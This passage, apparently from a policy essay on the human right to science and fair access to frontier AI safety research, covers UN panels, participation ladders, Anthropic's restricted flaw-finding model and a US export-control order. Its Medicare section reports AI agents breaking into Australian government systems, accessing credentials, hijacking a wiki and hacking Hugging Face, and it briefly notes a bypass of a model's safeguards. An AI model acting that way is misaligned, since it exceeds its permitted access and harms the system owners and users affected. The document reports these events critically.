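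The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies more directly. States have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. A 2025 report to the Council applied the first two to the whole life cycle of AI systems. Under the Principles, which aren't binding, companies should respect all the rights in the Covenant wherever they operate, whatever local law requires. An American developer therefore has a responsibility under Article 15, even though the American government has never agreed to be bound by it.

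Respecting a right mostly means not interfering with it, which limits what outsiders can ask for. A developer interferes with people's part in science if it silences its own researchers about a danger, or turns away qualified outside testers because of their ethnicity. It may not be interfering with anyone if it only keeps a good monitoring method to itself. A critic could answer that withholding a safeguard leaves people exposed to harm. That argument is stronger against a company whose own systems create the danger than against one that has a safeguard but no dangerous model.

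Developers can't easily claim a human right to keep their trade secrets. Article 15 protects authors' interests in their scientific work, but the Committee distinguishes this protection from most intellectual property rights. A trade secret is a legal interest that a state may have good reasons to protect but can weigh against other people's rights.

### Duties to people in other countries

As a party to the Covenant, Peru has obligations to an engineer in Lima who wants to join the institute's biological testing programme. The Committee expects developing states to seek international help if they lack money or technology. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the state that runs the institute also owes her anything.

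The Covenant's text partly supports her. States promise to act "individually and through international assistance and co-operation", and the Covenant, unlike the one on civil and political rights, doesn't limit their duties to people in their territory and under their jurisdiction. The Committee concluded that a state must regulate the multinational companies it can control, including what they do abroad, and provide remedies for their victims. When researchers study people in another country, the researchers' home state must also guarantee the rights of everyone involved.

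In 2011, a group of experts went further in the Maastricht Principles on Extraterritorial Obligations of States. Under them, a state has duties wherever it has effective control, wherever its acts or omissions have foreseeable effects on people's rights, and wherever it can exercise decisive influence. It must avoid conduct that creates a real risk of harm to rights abroad, and uncertainty about the effects does not excuse such conduct. It must also regulate companies whose main place of business is on its territory. On this view, the country where a frontier developer is based has duties to everyone the developer's systems could foreseeably harm.

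The experts said they were restating existing law, but states never adopted the text, and several governments have rejected its main idea. During negotiations on the complaints protocol in 2005, the United Kingdom, Canada, France and others said that international assistance was a moral obligation and not a legal entitlement. Similarly, the commentary to the UN Guiding Principles says that human rights law doesn't generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, although it doesn't generally forbid it either.

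Courts and treaty bodies have also disagreed about whether states have human rights duties to people abroad. The International Court of Justice wrote in 2004 that the Covenant's rights are "essentially territorial", though it still applied them to land under Israeli occupation. In 2021, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child accepted that a state can have jurisdiction over children abroad whom its carbon emissions foreseeably harm, but it dismissed the case because the children hadn't first gone to the national courts. The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view of jurisdiction in 2024, when it held that other European countries had none over young people in Portugal who had sued them over climate change. It was concerned that accepting jurisdiction could create duties to people almost anywhere in the world.

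That worry is reasonable, because if every state able to help a person owes her help, then dozens of states owe the engineer in Lima a place in a laboratory, and each can say that another should provide it. The worry is much weaker when a danger comes from a particular state's laboratory or company. It is then easy to tell which state has the duty, and that state only has to control what it already has the power to control. General international law has long required states not to let their territory be used to cause serious damage in another country, so this duty doesn't depend on the Maastricht Principles or even on the Covenant, and it could cover the United States too.

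Besson lists three groups of rights within the right to science: to take part in it, to share in its benefits, and to be protected from its harms. For people abroad, the claim to protection is the strongest. Their claim to share in the benefits is weaker and rests mainly on the Covenant's language about cooperation. A claim to be admitted to another country's research institute is weaker still, unless the applicant already lives in that country.

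Poorer countries sometimes rely instead on the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986 and which covers participation and fair distribution. This wouldn't settle the dispute, because some Western states are reluctant to treat that right as binding, as Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*. Those states include several that a claimant would most want to hold to it.

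### What UN human rights bodies said about AI in 2025 and 2026

UN human rights bodies have written a lot about AI in the past two years, mostly about how governments and companies use it. In 2025, the Working Group on business and human rights reported on buying and deploying AI systems. When asked about states that play no part in developing AI, its chair said the report didn't cover development, though the group thought human rights should shape every stage (GCHRAGD, *Working Group on Transnational Corporations*, 2025). The same year, *Artificial intelligence and creativity* (Xanthaki, 2025), by the UN's expert on cultural rights, urged states to set limits on corporations that use AI for profit, but it dealt with artists and creativity, not safety research.

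The UN human rights office addressed developers more directly in June 2026, in a report on what states must do about AI. It said that states must regulate private companies throughout the AI supply chain, including developers, and that supervisors should be able to order independent audits of high-risk systems, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The office also wanted states to remove excessive trade-secret claims that keep people from getting justice, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. That would help people whom a system has already harmed more than researchers who want to study it before it harms anyone. The office's examples of where precaution matters most also concerned the use of AI, in areas such as policing, border control, welfare and the military.

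Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote in an open letter on September 14, 2026 that the few states hosting the leading frontier AI companies have "a particular obligation" to make them act responsibly, and that voluntary self-regulation is "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He wanted those states to verify what AI systems can do and to make companies report serious incidents. He also called for immediate precautionary limits on recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI) until the necessary safety research is complete, according to El Balad's *مفوض الأمم المتحدة لحقوق الإنسان يطالب بإجراءات عاجلة لضبط الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

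One of his requests is close to a duty to share safety research. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* reports that he asked the companies to exchange information about effective safeguards and lessons from safety incidents. But the request was part of a call for industry-wide cooperation, so other developers would benefit first. The rights he described as threatened included life, food, privacy, health and security. These are good grounds for demanding protection, but they give an outside scientist a weaker basis for claiming access to safety research than Article 15 does.

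The Committee could close some of these gaps by explaining how Article 15 applies to frontier AI. It missed one opportunity in November 2025, when it adopted a general comment on the environment and sustainable development that didn't mention AI. Surasky (2025) called this omission unacceptable in *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. In February 2026 the Committee held what its chair, Preeti Saran, described as an initial reflection on AI and the Covenant's rights. At the end of that session, the Committee couldn't confirm the dates of its next one because the UN was short of money.

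## Who takes part in deciding what is researched

A government might claim to honour a right to take part in decisions about science merely by putting a report online, or it might give outsiders a vote on which projects get money. Several international bodies now assess, discuss or carry out AI safety research, and they differ greatly in how much say they give people outside the laboratories.

### From being informed to having a vote

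In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, an American specialist in urban policy, ranked the ways officials involve residents in decisions on a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" residents and give them no influence. Informing, consultation and placation come next. Arnstein called these tokenism, because residents may hear and be heard but officials still make the decision. Residents have real power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

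Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the ladder to AI. They argue for a "Right to AI", meaning that people who live with AI systems should help to govern them, and divide AI governance into four tiers. On the lowest tier, people are customers who can at most fill in a survey. On the second, companies collect feedback and decide what to do with it. On the third, governments set the rules. On the top tier, citizens set the rules, for instance through assemblies that oversee how a system is used.

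These tiers mix up who is in charge with how much say everyone else has. A company that let its users veto a release could still be on the second tier, below a dictatorship that consulted nobody. For decisions about research, it is clearer to ask what an outsider can do.

| Level | What the outsider can do | Example in AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Read what others decided or found | A developer publishes the results of its safety tests |
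| Consulted | Give an opinion that others can ignore | A ministry invites comments on its research priorities |
| Seat | Join the discussion and help to write the text | A Ugandan scientist helps to draft an international assessment |
| Vote | Help to settle the outcome under a fixed rule | A board member votes on which projects get funding |

A seat on a small committee can carry more influence than a vote in a large body, because one stubborn member can often get a paragraph changed, while one vote among 193 rarely changes anything. But if nobody has to follow the committee's advice, the seat may do no more than placate whoever holds it.

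Most frontier safety research is near the bottom of this table. Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). These companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. An engineer in Lima learns about this research when a company publishes it, and the company doesn't have to ask her what it should study next.

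### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote, created the UN's 40-member scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Secretary-General runs an open call for panel candidates and proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. Members serve three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

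More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly had passed the resolution creating the panel without a vote, but the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and insisted on a vote on the appointments. The appointments were approved by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ukraine supported the panel but suspected that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest.

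The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two each, eight members are from African countries, and four are from Latin America and the Caribbean. The other 156 UN member states, including Kenya and Peru, have no national on the panel. This was unavoidable with 40 seats, and it matters less than it would in a parliament because members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government.

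The panel first met in March 2026 and published its first assessment on July 1, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. The members agreed on the text by "broad consensus", and none had to endorse every point. This stops a single member from blocking a finding, but makes it harder to tell how many members doubted it.

The members have real influence over the assessment but very little over research. The resolution asks them to assess existing studies, not to commission new ones, and it excludes military AI. They can still point out gaps, and funders may listen. Their examples of gaps include AI's effects on jobs, its environmental costs, and how far it helps non-state groups to make biological weapons. These examples don't include how to keep control of AI agents, although the same United Nations report says reliable methods for this are lacking. A funder who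 used the examples as a research agenda would miss one of the main problems in frontier safety.

The Global Dialogue is open to every government, and to companies, scientists and civil society groups. It first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, according to the United Nations, and will meet in New York in 2027. The resolution limits it to two days a year. If each of the 193 member states spoke for three minutes, that would take almost ten hours, not counting time for the other participants.

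Nobody votes on research there. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will also try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Most participants are therefore consulted, and the co-chairs decide which of their opinions go into the summary.

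Rebecca Finlay co-led the Geneva session on safe and trustworthy AI. She runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies helped to found. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) writes that the panel collects the evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. This division of labour is sensible, but the resolution doesn't require any laboratory or research ministry to follow that direction.

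### The Safety Report and the government institutes

The *International AI Safety Report* predates the UN panel and is separate from it. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated one person to an advisory panel. The independent experts who wrote the report, led by Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over its content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

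This protects the text from governments that want to remove awkward findings. It also gives a country's nominee less power than the title suggests. More than 160 UN member states had no nominee. Australia was well placed to take part. Its representative was a research director at CSIRO, the national science agency, and four Australian groups from civil society and industry also contributed (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). A country without such groups would struggle to send anyone, even if invited.

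The government institutes have more direct control over research, because they run tests themselves. Their network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is the name Finlay uses. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They did not include China or any Latin American country.

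Bodies with more members therefore tend to have less power over research. Every country can attend the Dialogue, but it controls no research. The panel has members from 37 countries and assesses other people's studies. The network, which began with ten members, runs joint tests. A frontier developer answers mostly to its own managers when it chooses what to study. Funders also shape the agenda, regardless of who sits on the committees.

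The bodies are not fully independent of one another. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and worked on the Singapore Consensus, the 2025 list of research priorities. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its main points. This overlap isn't improper, since few people know the field well, but it means a government that hears the same warning from all three hasn't heard it from three separate groups.

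The UN's advisory body compared seven initiatives and found that 118 countries were in none of them. Since 2024, those countries have gained a place at the Dialogue and a vote on who joins the panel. Neither change would affect the count, because the advisory body left out UN initiatives. In July 2026 the panel still reported that 118 countries weren't engaged in major AI governance discussions, citing the UN's trade and development agency. That figure looks like the old count repeated, so it is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

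*At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 128 delegations spoke about AI at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. But these speeches don't give countries a say in which projects researchers choose.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

On September 23, 2026, France chaired a UN Security Council meeting on AI. The day before, The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed four outside speakers: Bengio and three people from AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

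Altman told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, better ways to verify companies' claims, and international reporting of serious incidents. These measures would shape what safety researchers work on, and Amodei runs a company that the standards would cover.

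A former OECD official objected in IPS Journal that, apart from the representatives of member countries, no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke. The Council could have included a woman by inviting Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the UN panel with Bengio. The former official also complained that the speakers did not discuss AI's effects on work, inequality and online violence against women.

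The complaint about speakers is stronger than the one about topics. The Council deals with peace and security, and the writer concedes that this mandate limited the discussion. But the Council could have invited a few more speakers in 2026 alongside the company heads. No company heads briefed it at its debate a year earlier, when the briefers were Secretary-General António Guterres, Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

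Developing countries did speak as members of the Council. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that such countries couldn't be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards they had little part in shaping. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted bodies like the Council to share best practices and help countries build their own expertise, and he opposed a global regulatory scheme, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* in The Indian Express.

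### What participation is for

Outsiders often know about failures that a laboratory wouldn't think to look for. Machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, according to the United Nations report, and safeguards may not fit local crimes, such as East African scams that use mobile money.

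Local knowledge can protect people far away. If a model's safeguard against helping with weapons fails in Tigrinya, an attacker in any country can write the request in Tigrinya. Local knowledge is less useful for some other safety research. Someone studying the numbers inside a model needs mathematics and access to the model, and gains little from knowing how people pay for things in Nairobi.

Participation can also make a decision more legitimate, especially one about how much risk people should bear. As a compromise for technical fields such as aviation, Mushkani and colleagues suggest that communities set the values and objectives and specialists settle the technical details. In AI safety, a citizens' assembly might decide that preventing mass-casualty attacks should come before reducing rude answers, and leave the choice of method to engineers. But some decisions, such as whether to spend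 more on tests than on interpretability, depend on both values and technical judgment.

Mushkani and colleagues start from the democratic idea that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Because a catastrophe could affect everybody on Earth, this principle would give everybody a say in what is researched. Most people would have to be represented by someone else, which leaves the question of how to choose the representatives.

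A third purpose is trust. The United Kingdom told the General Assembly that governments would use the panel's reports widely only if they trusted its independence and rigour. A Chinese ministry will probably find a test result more convincing if Chinese scientists helped to design the test. But membership doesn't guarantee trust. The panel has two American members, yet the American government, which has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, voted against appointing it.

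### What participation costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback. Newswav's *UN leaders are concerned about AI’s potential harms* quotes Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London think tank, who called the two UN bodies "by far the world's most globally inclusive approach to governing AI" but doubted that the UN could keep up with the technology. A study cited by the panel found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold between one annual Dialogue and the next.

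The panel itself, however, wrote its assessment in about three months with members on every inhabited continent, so a panel with broad membership can work quickly. It was quick partly because it wasn't asking any government to give something up. Negotiations over binding rules are much harder, and according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis.

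A dangerous finding is more likely to leak when more people read it. If each reader has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 10 readers, 33 percent with 40 and 86 percent with 193. This is a good reason to limit who reads the most hazardous results, but a poor one for keeping people out of decisions about priorities, because a committee can decide that biological weapons tests deserve more money without seeing the test questions.

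The hardest problem may be that a state's representative doesn't necessarily speak for its people. At the General Assembly, Iran called for developing countries to be heard, but an Iranian dissident who worries about AI surveillance could hardly count on her government to raise that concern. If every state had a vote, authoritarian governments would have a say over research into surveillance and censorship. Under the panel's rules, individuals are appointed through an open call, which reduces this risk, although governments can also nominate candidates.

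The convener of a meeting can also dominate it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) had one leader from Beijing and one from Cambridge, and contributors from countries including Brazil, Germany, Russia and Sri Lanka. But about three quarters of the 44 contributing organisations were based in China. The report's recommendation of a UN-centred system may well be right, but the contributor list doesn't show that it has worldwide support.

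Decision rules can keep one powerful government from blocking everyone else. Under the OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, an independent technical body assesses each country and governments approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", according to IPS Journal, so a country can't block criticism of itself without support from another. A similar rule could let an international research body publish findings about a developer even if the developer's home government objected, though two allied governments could still block publication.

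### Whether new members change the agenda

If a laboratory or funder changed its projects after new people joined the body advising it, that would be good evidence that participation affects what is researched. Nobody appears to have published such evidence for the UN panel, the Dialogue, the Safety Report or the institutes' network.

Smaller projects are more encouraging. Mushkani and colleagues examined nine in which outsiders helped build or study AI systems. In one, speakers of African languages worked with linguists and researchers on machine translation and produced datasets and benchmarks for more than 30 languages, many of which commercial developers had neglected. In another, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for distributing donations. When researchers ran it on past data, it sent more donations to organisations in poorer areas than the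 human-led process had, and participants said they trusted the decisions more.

These cases show that participation can change what researchers build, at least when participants do some of the work. They are weaker evidence about committees. Mushkani and colleagues chose them as examples, most were specific to one setting, and many involved sharing knowledge more than power. Outside organisations repackaged some of the African translation work as products. None of the nine cases concerned loss of control or weapons.

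Comparing the UN panel's assessment with the Safety Report doesn't show whether wider membership changes what a panel covers. The UN panel devoted a whole part of its assessment to culture, personal autonomy and child safety, and its planned briefs include one on children and one on the environment. Its wider membership could explain this, but so could its instructions, since the General Assembly asked it to cover AI's opportunities and social impacts as well as its risks. The Tigrinya example doesn't settle the matter either. The panel has an Ethiopian member, but a panel without one could also have cited the finding, which other researchers had already published in 2025.

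A better test may come from the *Global South State of AI Safety Report*, which was still in preparation when Finlay wrote about it in July 2026. If its contributors cover roughly the same subject as the Safety Report but rank the problems very differently, that would suggest the choice of authors matters. It would not show whether any laboratory would change its plans.

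## Who can use the results

People who have no say in what a laboratory studies can still benefit from its findings, but only if the findings reach them, which takes several steps.

### From the laboratory to the user

Suppose researchers in California find a way to stop medical chatbots from giving dangerous advice about drug doses. A nurse in Kenya uses a chatbot that a local company built from a freely available model. She benefits only if everything in the table happens.

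| Step | What has to happen | Who drops out, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The researchers describe the method in enough detail for others to repeat it | Everyone outside the company, if it keeps the method secret |
| Tools | Someone releases working code and tests | Small teams that would have to rebuild the software from a description |
| Models and computing power | The local company can run and retrain its model | Teams without chips, or without permission to use the model they need |
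| Local expertise | Someone checks the method in Swahili and against the drugs that Kenyan clinics stock | Speakers of languages with few trained testers |
| Adoption | The company puts the safeguard into its product, and the clinic installs the update | Users of old or neglected products |

If each of the five steps stops half of the people who reach it, about 3 percent of those who need the safeguard get past all five. Losing nobody at the publication step would raise that to only about 6 percent, so free papers don't achieve much by themselves.

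The nurse could skip most of these steps by using a large developer's own chatbot. When the developer installs the safeguard on its servers, every user gets it immediately, including people in countries with no AI researchers. This is a good reason not to judge benefits only by who can read the paper or run the code. But the nurse would then depend on the developer and its government for continued access, and the safeguard might still work badly in Swahili.

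### The language gap

The UN's scientific panel reported that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. Part of the cause is how models break text into small pieces before processing it. This step puts non-Western languages at a disadvantage, according to a Stanford index cited in *Artificial intelligence and international solidarity* (2024) by Cecilia Bailliet, the UN's independent expert on human rights and solidarity between countries.

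Researchers also study safety much less in other languages than in English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications on language model safety from 2020 to 2024 and reported in 2025 that this gap was growing. Even non-English languages with plenty of training data got little attention. The review covered computational linguistics conferences and workshops, so it is weaker evidence about developers' internal work.

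The government institutes have started to test models in other languages. In a joint exercise led by Singapore, they gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The safeguards' effectiveness varied with the language and the type of harm. Automatic grading also matched human grading more closely in some languages than in others, so a developer that relies on it could miss failures. Kenya was the only African participant. The exercise didn't include Spanish, Arabic or Hindi, which each have hundreds of millions of speakers.

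The Covenant forbids discrimination based on language. If testing only in English is discrimination, lawyers would call it indirect, because the developer isn't singling anyone out. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a particular group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. Bailliet quotes a UNESCO example of an algorithm that judges people's creditworthiness by how they use their mobile phones, which puts women at a disadvantage in communities where few of them own one.

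Developers have reasons to start with English. Most of their testers know it, and each additional language costs money. Those reasons could justify testing English first, but they are a weaker excuse for selling a chatbot in Swahili without testing it in that language, because the company has already decided that Swahili speakers are worth having as customers.

### Early access to a flaw-finding model

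In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic didn't release it to the public, but gave some organisations early access to use it for defence. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, all headquartered in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

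Anthropic restricted the model mainly because attackers could use it too. It expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first. It also gave a political reason, saying that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. The new partners had to meet security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools, but that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

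Choosing partners by the number of people at risk has a clear advantage over choosing them by willingness to pay, because it counts a poor person as much as a rich one. But it favours makers of software used worldwide, and most of them are in rich countries. A system holding the health records of everyone in Peru would cover about 34 million people. Anthropic described 100 million as typical of its partners, not as a minimum, so Peru's health ministry might still have qualified, though it would have had a harder case to make than Microsoft.

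Many people outside the programme could still benefit, because a repair to widely used software protects anyone who installs it. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls, and the repair is available worldwide. It is harder to say how many flaws have been repaired. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, based on Anthropic's figures for November 2.

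| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Entered in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, including those since fixed | 5,083 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

About 4 percent of the reported flaws had a fix. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) had counted 202 fixes in September, so the ledger gained only 15 in about two months.

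These figures make the programme look worse than it is. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without appearing in it. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. The total number of repairs is therefore unknown, but certainly well above the ledger's 217.

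The backlog is in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down so they could keep up. In October the company said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws because it didn't have enough people. It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every report, and it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. He examined 34 and concluded that 19 weren't security flaws.

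Anthropic's announcements contain no evidence that it chose its partners on a forbidden ground. It had a strong security reason to withhold the model from the public, but a weaker one to withhold it from organisations that could pass a background check and protect the model as well as the partners did. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. The programme probably favoured richer countries, but without a list of applicants, outsiders can't tell how much of that came from the choice of partners and how much from where the software industry is.

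An older argument for openness looks weaker after this episode. *Minding the AI Power Gap* (Gruver-Barr and LaForge, 2023) argued that AI is software, not a weapon of mass destruction, and that trying to contain it could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. The paper may be right about the gap, but a model that finds flaws in every major operating system is dangerous enough to justify some delay. An early release could badly hurt a poor country with outdated computers.

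### The June export-control order

Companies can restrict access, and so can their governments. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models: Mythos 5, which has powerful hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a publicly released version with safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

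Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. On June 26 the department let it restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", including their foreign staff. Anthropic said these were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

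The government acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it feared would give users access to the model's hacking abilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds it used: a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the fear about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could do, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner worldwide.

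Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the technique exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes a less sympathetic security researcher, Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it.

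This case comes much closer than Glasswing to discrimination on a forbidden ground, because the order explicitly used nationality. Although nationality is not quite the same as national origin, and the Covenant doesn't bind the United States, the order would have had difficulty passing the Covenant's test for limiting rights. A way around a safeguard works as well for an American criminal as for a Canadian one, so nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. Exempting vetted partners was less restrictive, and the government did so two weeks later. The government's best defence is that the danger was unfamiliar and it needed time to find out how serious it was. That could excuse a blanket order for a few days, but such an order didn't have to single out foreigners.

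In practice, Americans and foreigners lost access to the same models for the first two weeks. From June 26, some American organisations could use Mythos 5 again while organisations abroad were still waiting. Lifting the controls restored everyone's access to Fable 5, but organisations still needed approval to use Mythos 5.

The consequences for safety research could last longer, because the episode gives any foreign institute a reason not to base a long project on a model that another government can withdraw overnight. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards by attacking them before the launch. As worded, the order would have required a licence before Anthropic could give the institute's British staff access again. A researcher in Nairobi who was studying Fable in June could switch to one of Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't cover, but couldn't finish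 the original study until July. The number of studies interrupted is unknown.

### Notice of the Medicare breach

In the Medicare case, Australia lacked information about what an AI agent had done to Australian computers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, less than eight weeks after the agent got in, and the company took another 29 days to send an email.

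The Australian side was slow too. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the email for about a day and a half. Its staff did not confirm that the flaw was real until September 15. The news reached the prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, which makes the first delay easier to understand. It attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company could have telephoned in August to say it was still checking, although a false alarm does waste a government's time. The extra weeks didn't make the email accurate either. In it, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but on September 29 the company said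 the agent had accessed them, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). By then OpenAI had also identified activity at three other Australian agencies. It apologised and promised technical help.

There is no sign that OpenAI discriminated against Australia; it seems to have been slow in general. It confirmed only after a Reuters report that its agents had hijacked a German wiki (Nolan, 2026). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that when another OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI didn't notice until well after others had contained the attack.

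Nor was there a good security reason to keep the victim waiting, since an agency can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about.

The same delay could do more damage in a poorer country. Services Australia has security analysts on duty around the clock and could call on an intelligence agency for help. A health ministry with two IT staff might not have read the email for weeks, or might not have had a mailbox for such warnings. The same email from a developer is therefore much less useful as a warning to some countries than to others.

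In November the Australian government said it would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluations of their models. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the obligations would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia, but the government hasn't published draft legislation or said which companies the law would cover. A country with a smaller market could pass the same law, but a developer might find it cheaper to leave than to comply. Australia could help such countries by sharing what it learns, unless the law makes incident reports confidential.

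### How to measure whether benefits are shared fairly

For programmes that choose whom to admit, one useful measure is conditional demographic disparity, which Bailliet recommends as standard statistical evidence of automated discrimination. The simple version compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the acceptances:

disparity = (group's share of refusals) − (group's share of acceptances)

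A positive number means the group does worse than others. The conditional version calculates this number separately for each set of applicants who are alike in some relevant way, then averages the results, weighted by the number of applicants in each set. In an invented example, 200 organisations apply for a model like Mythos.

| Applicants | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries, widely used software | 40 | 40 |
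| Poorer countries, widely used software | 10 | 10 |
| Richer countries, other software | 2 | 18 |
| Poorer countries, other software | 8 | 72 |

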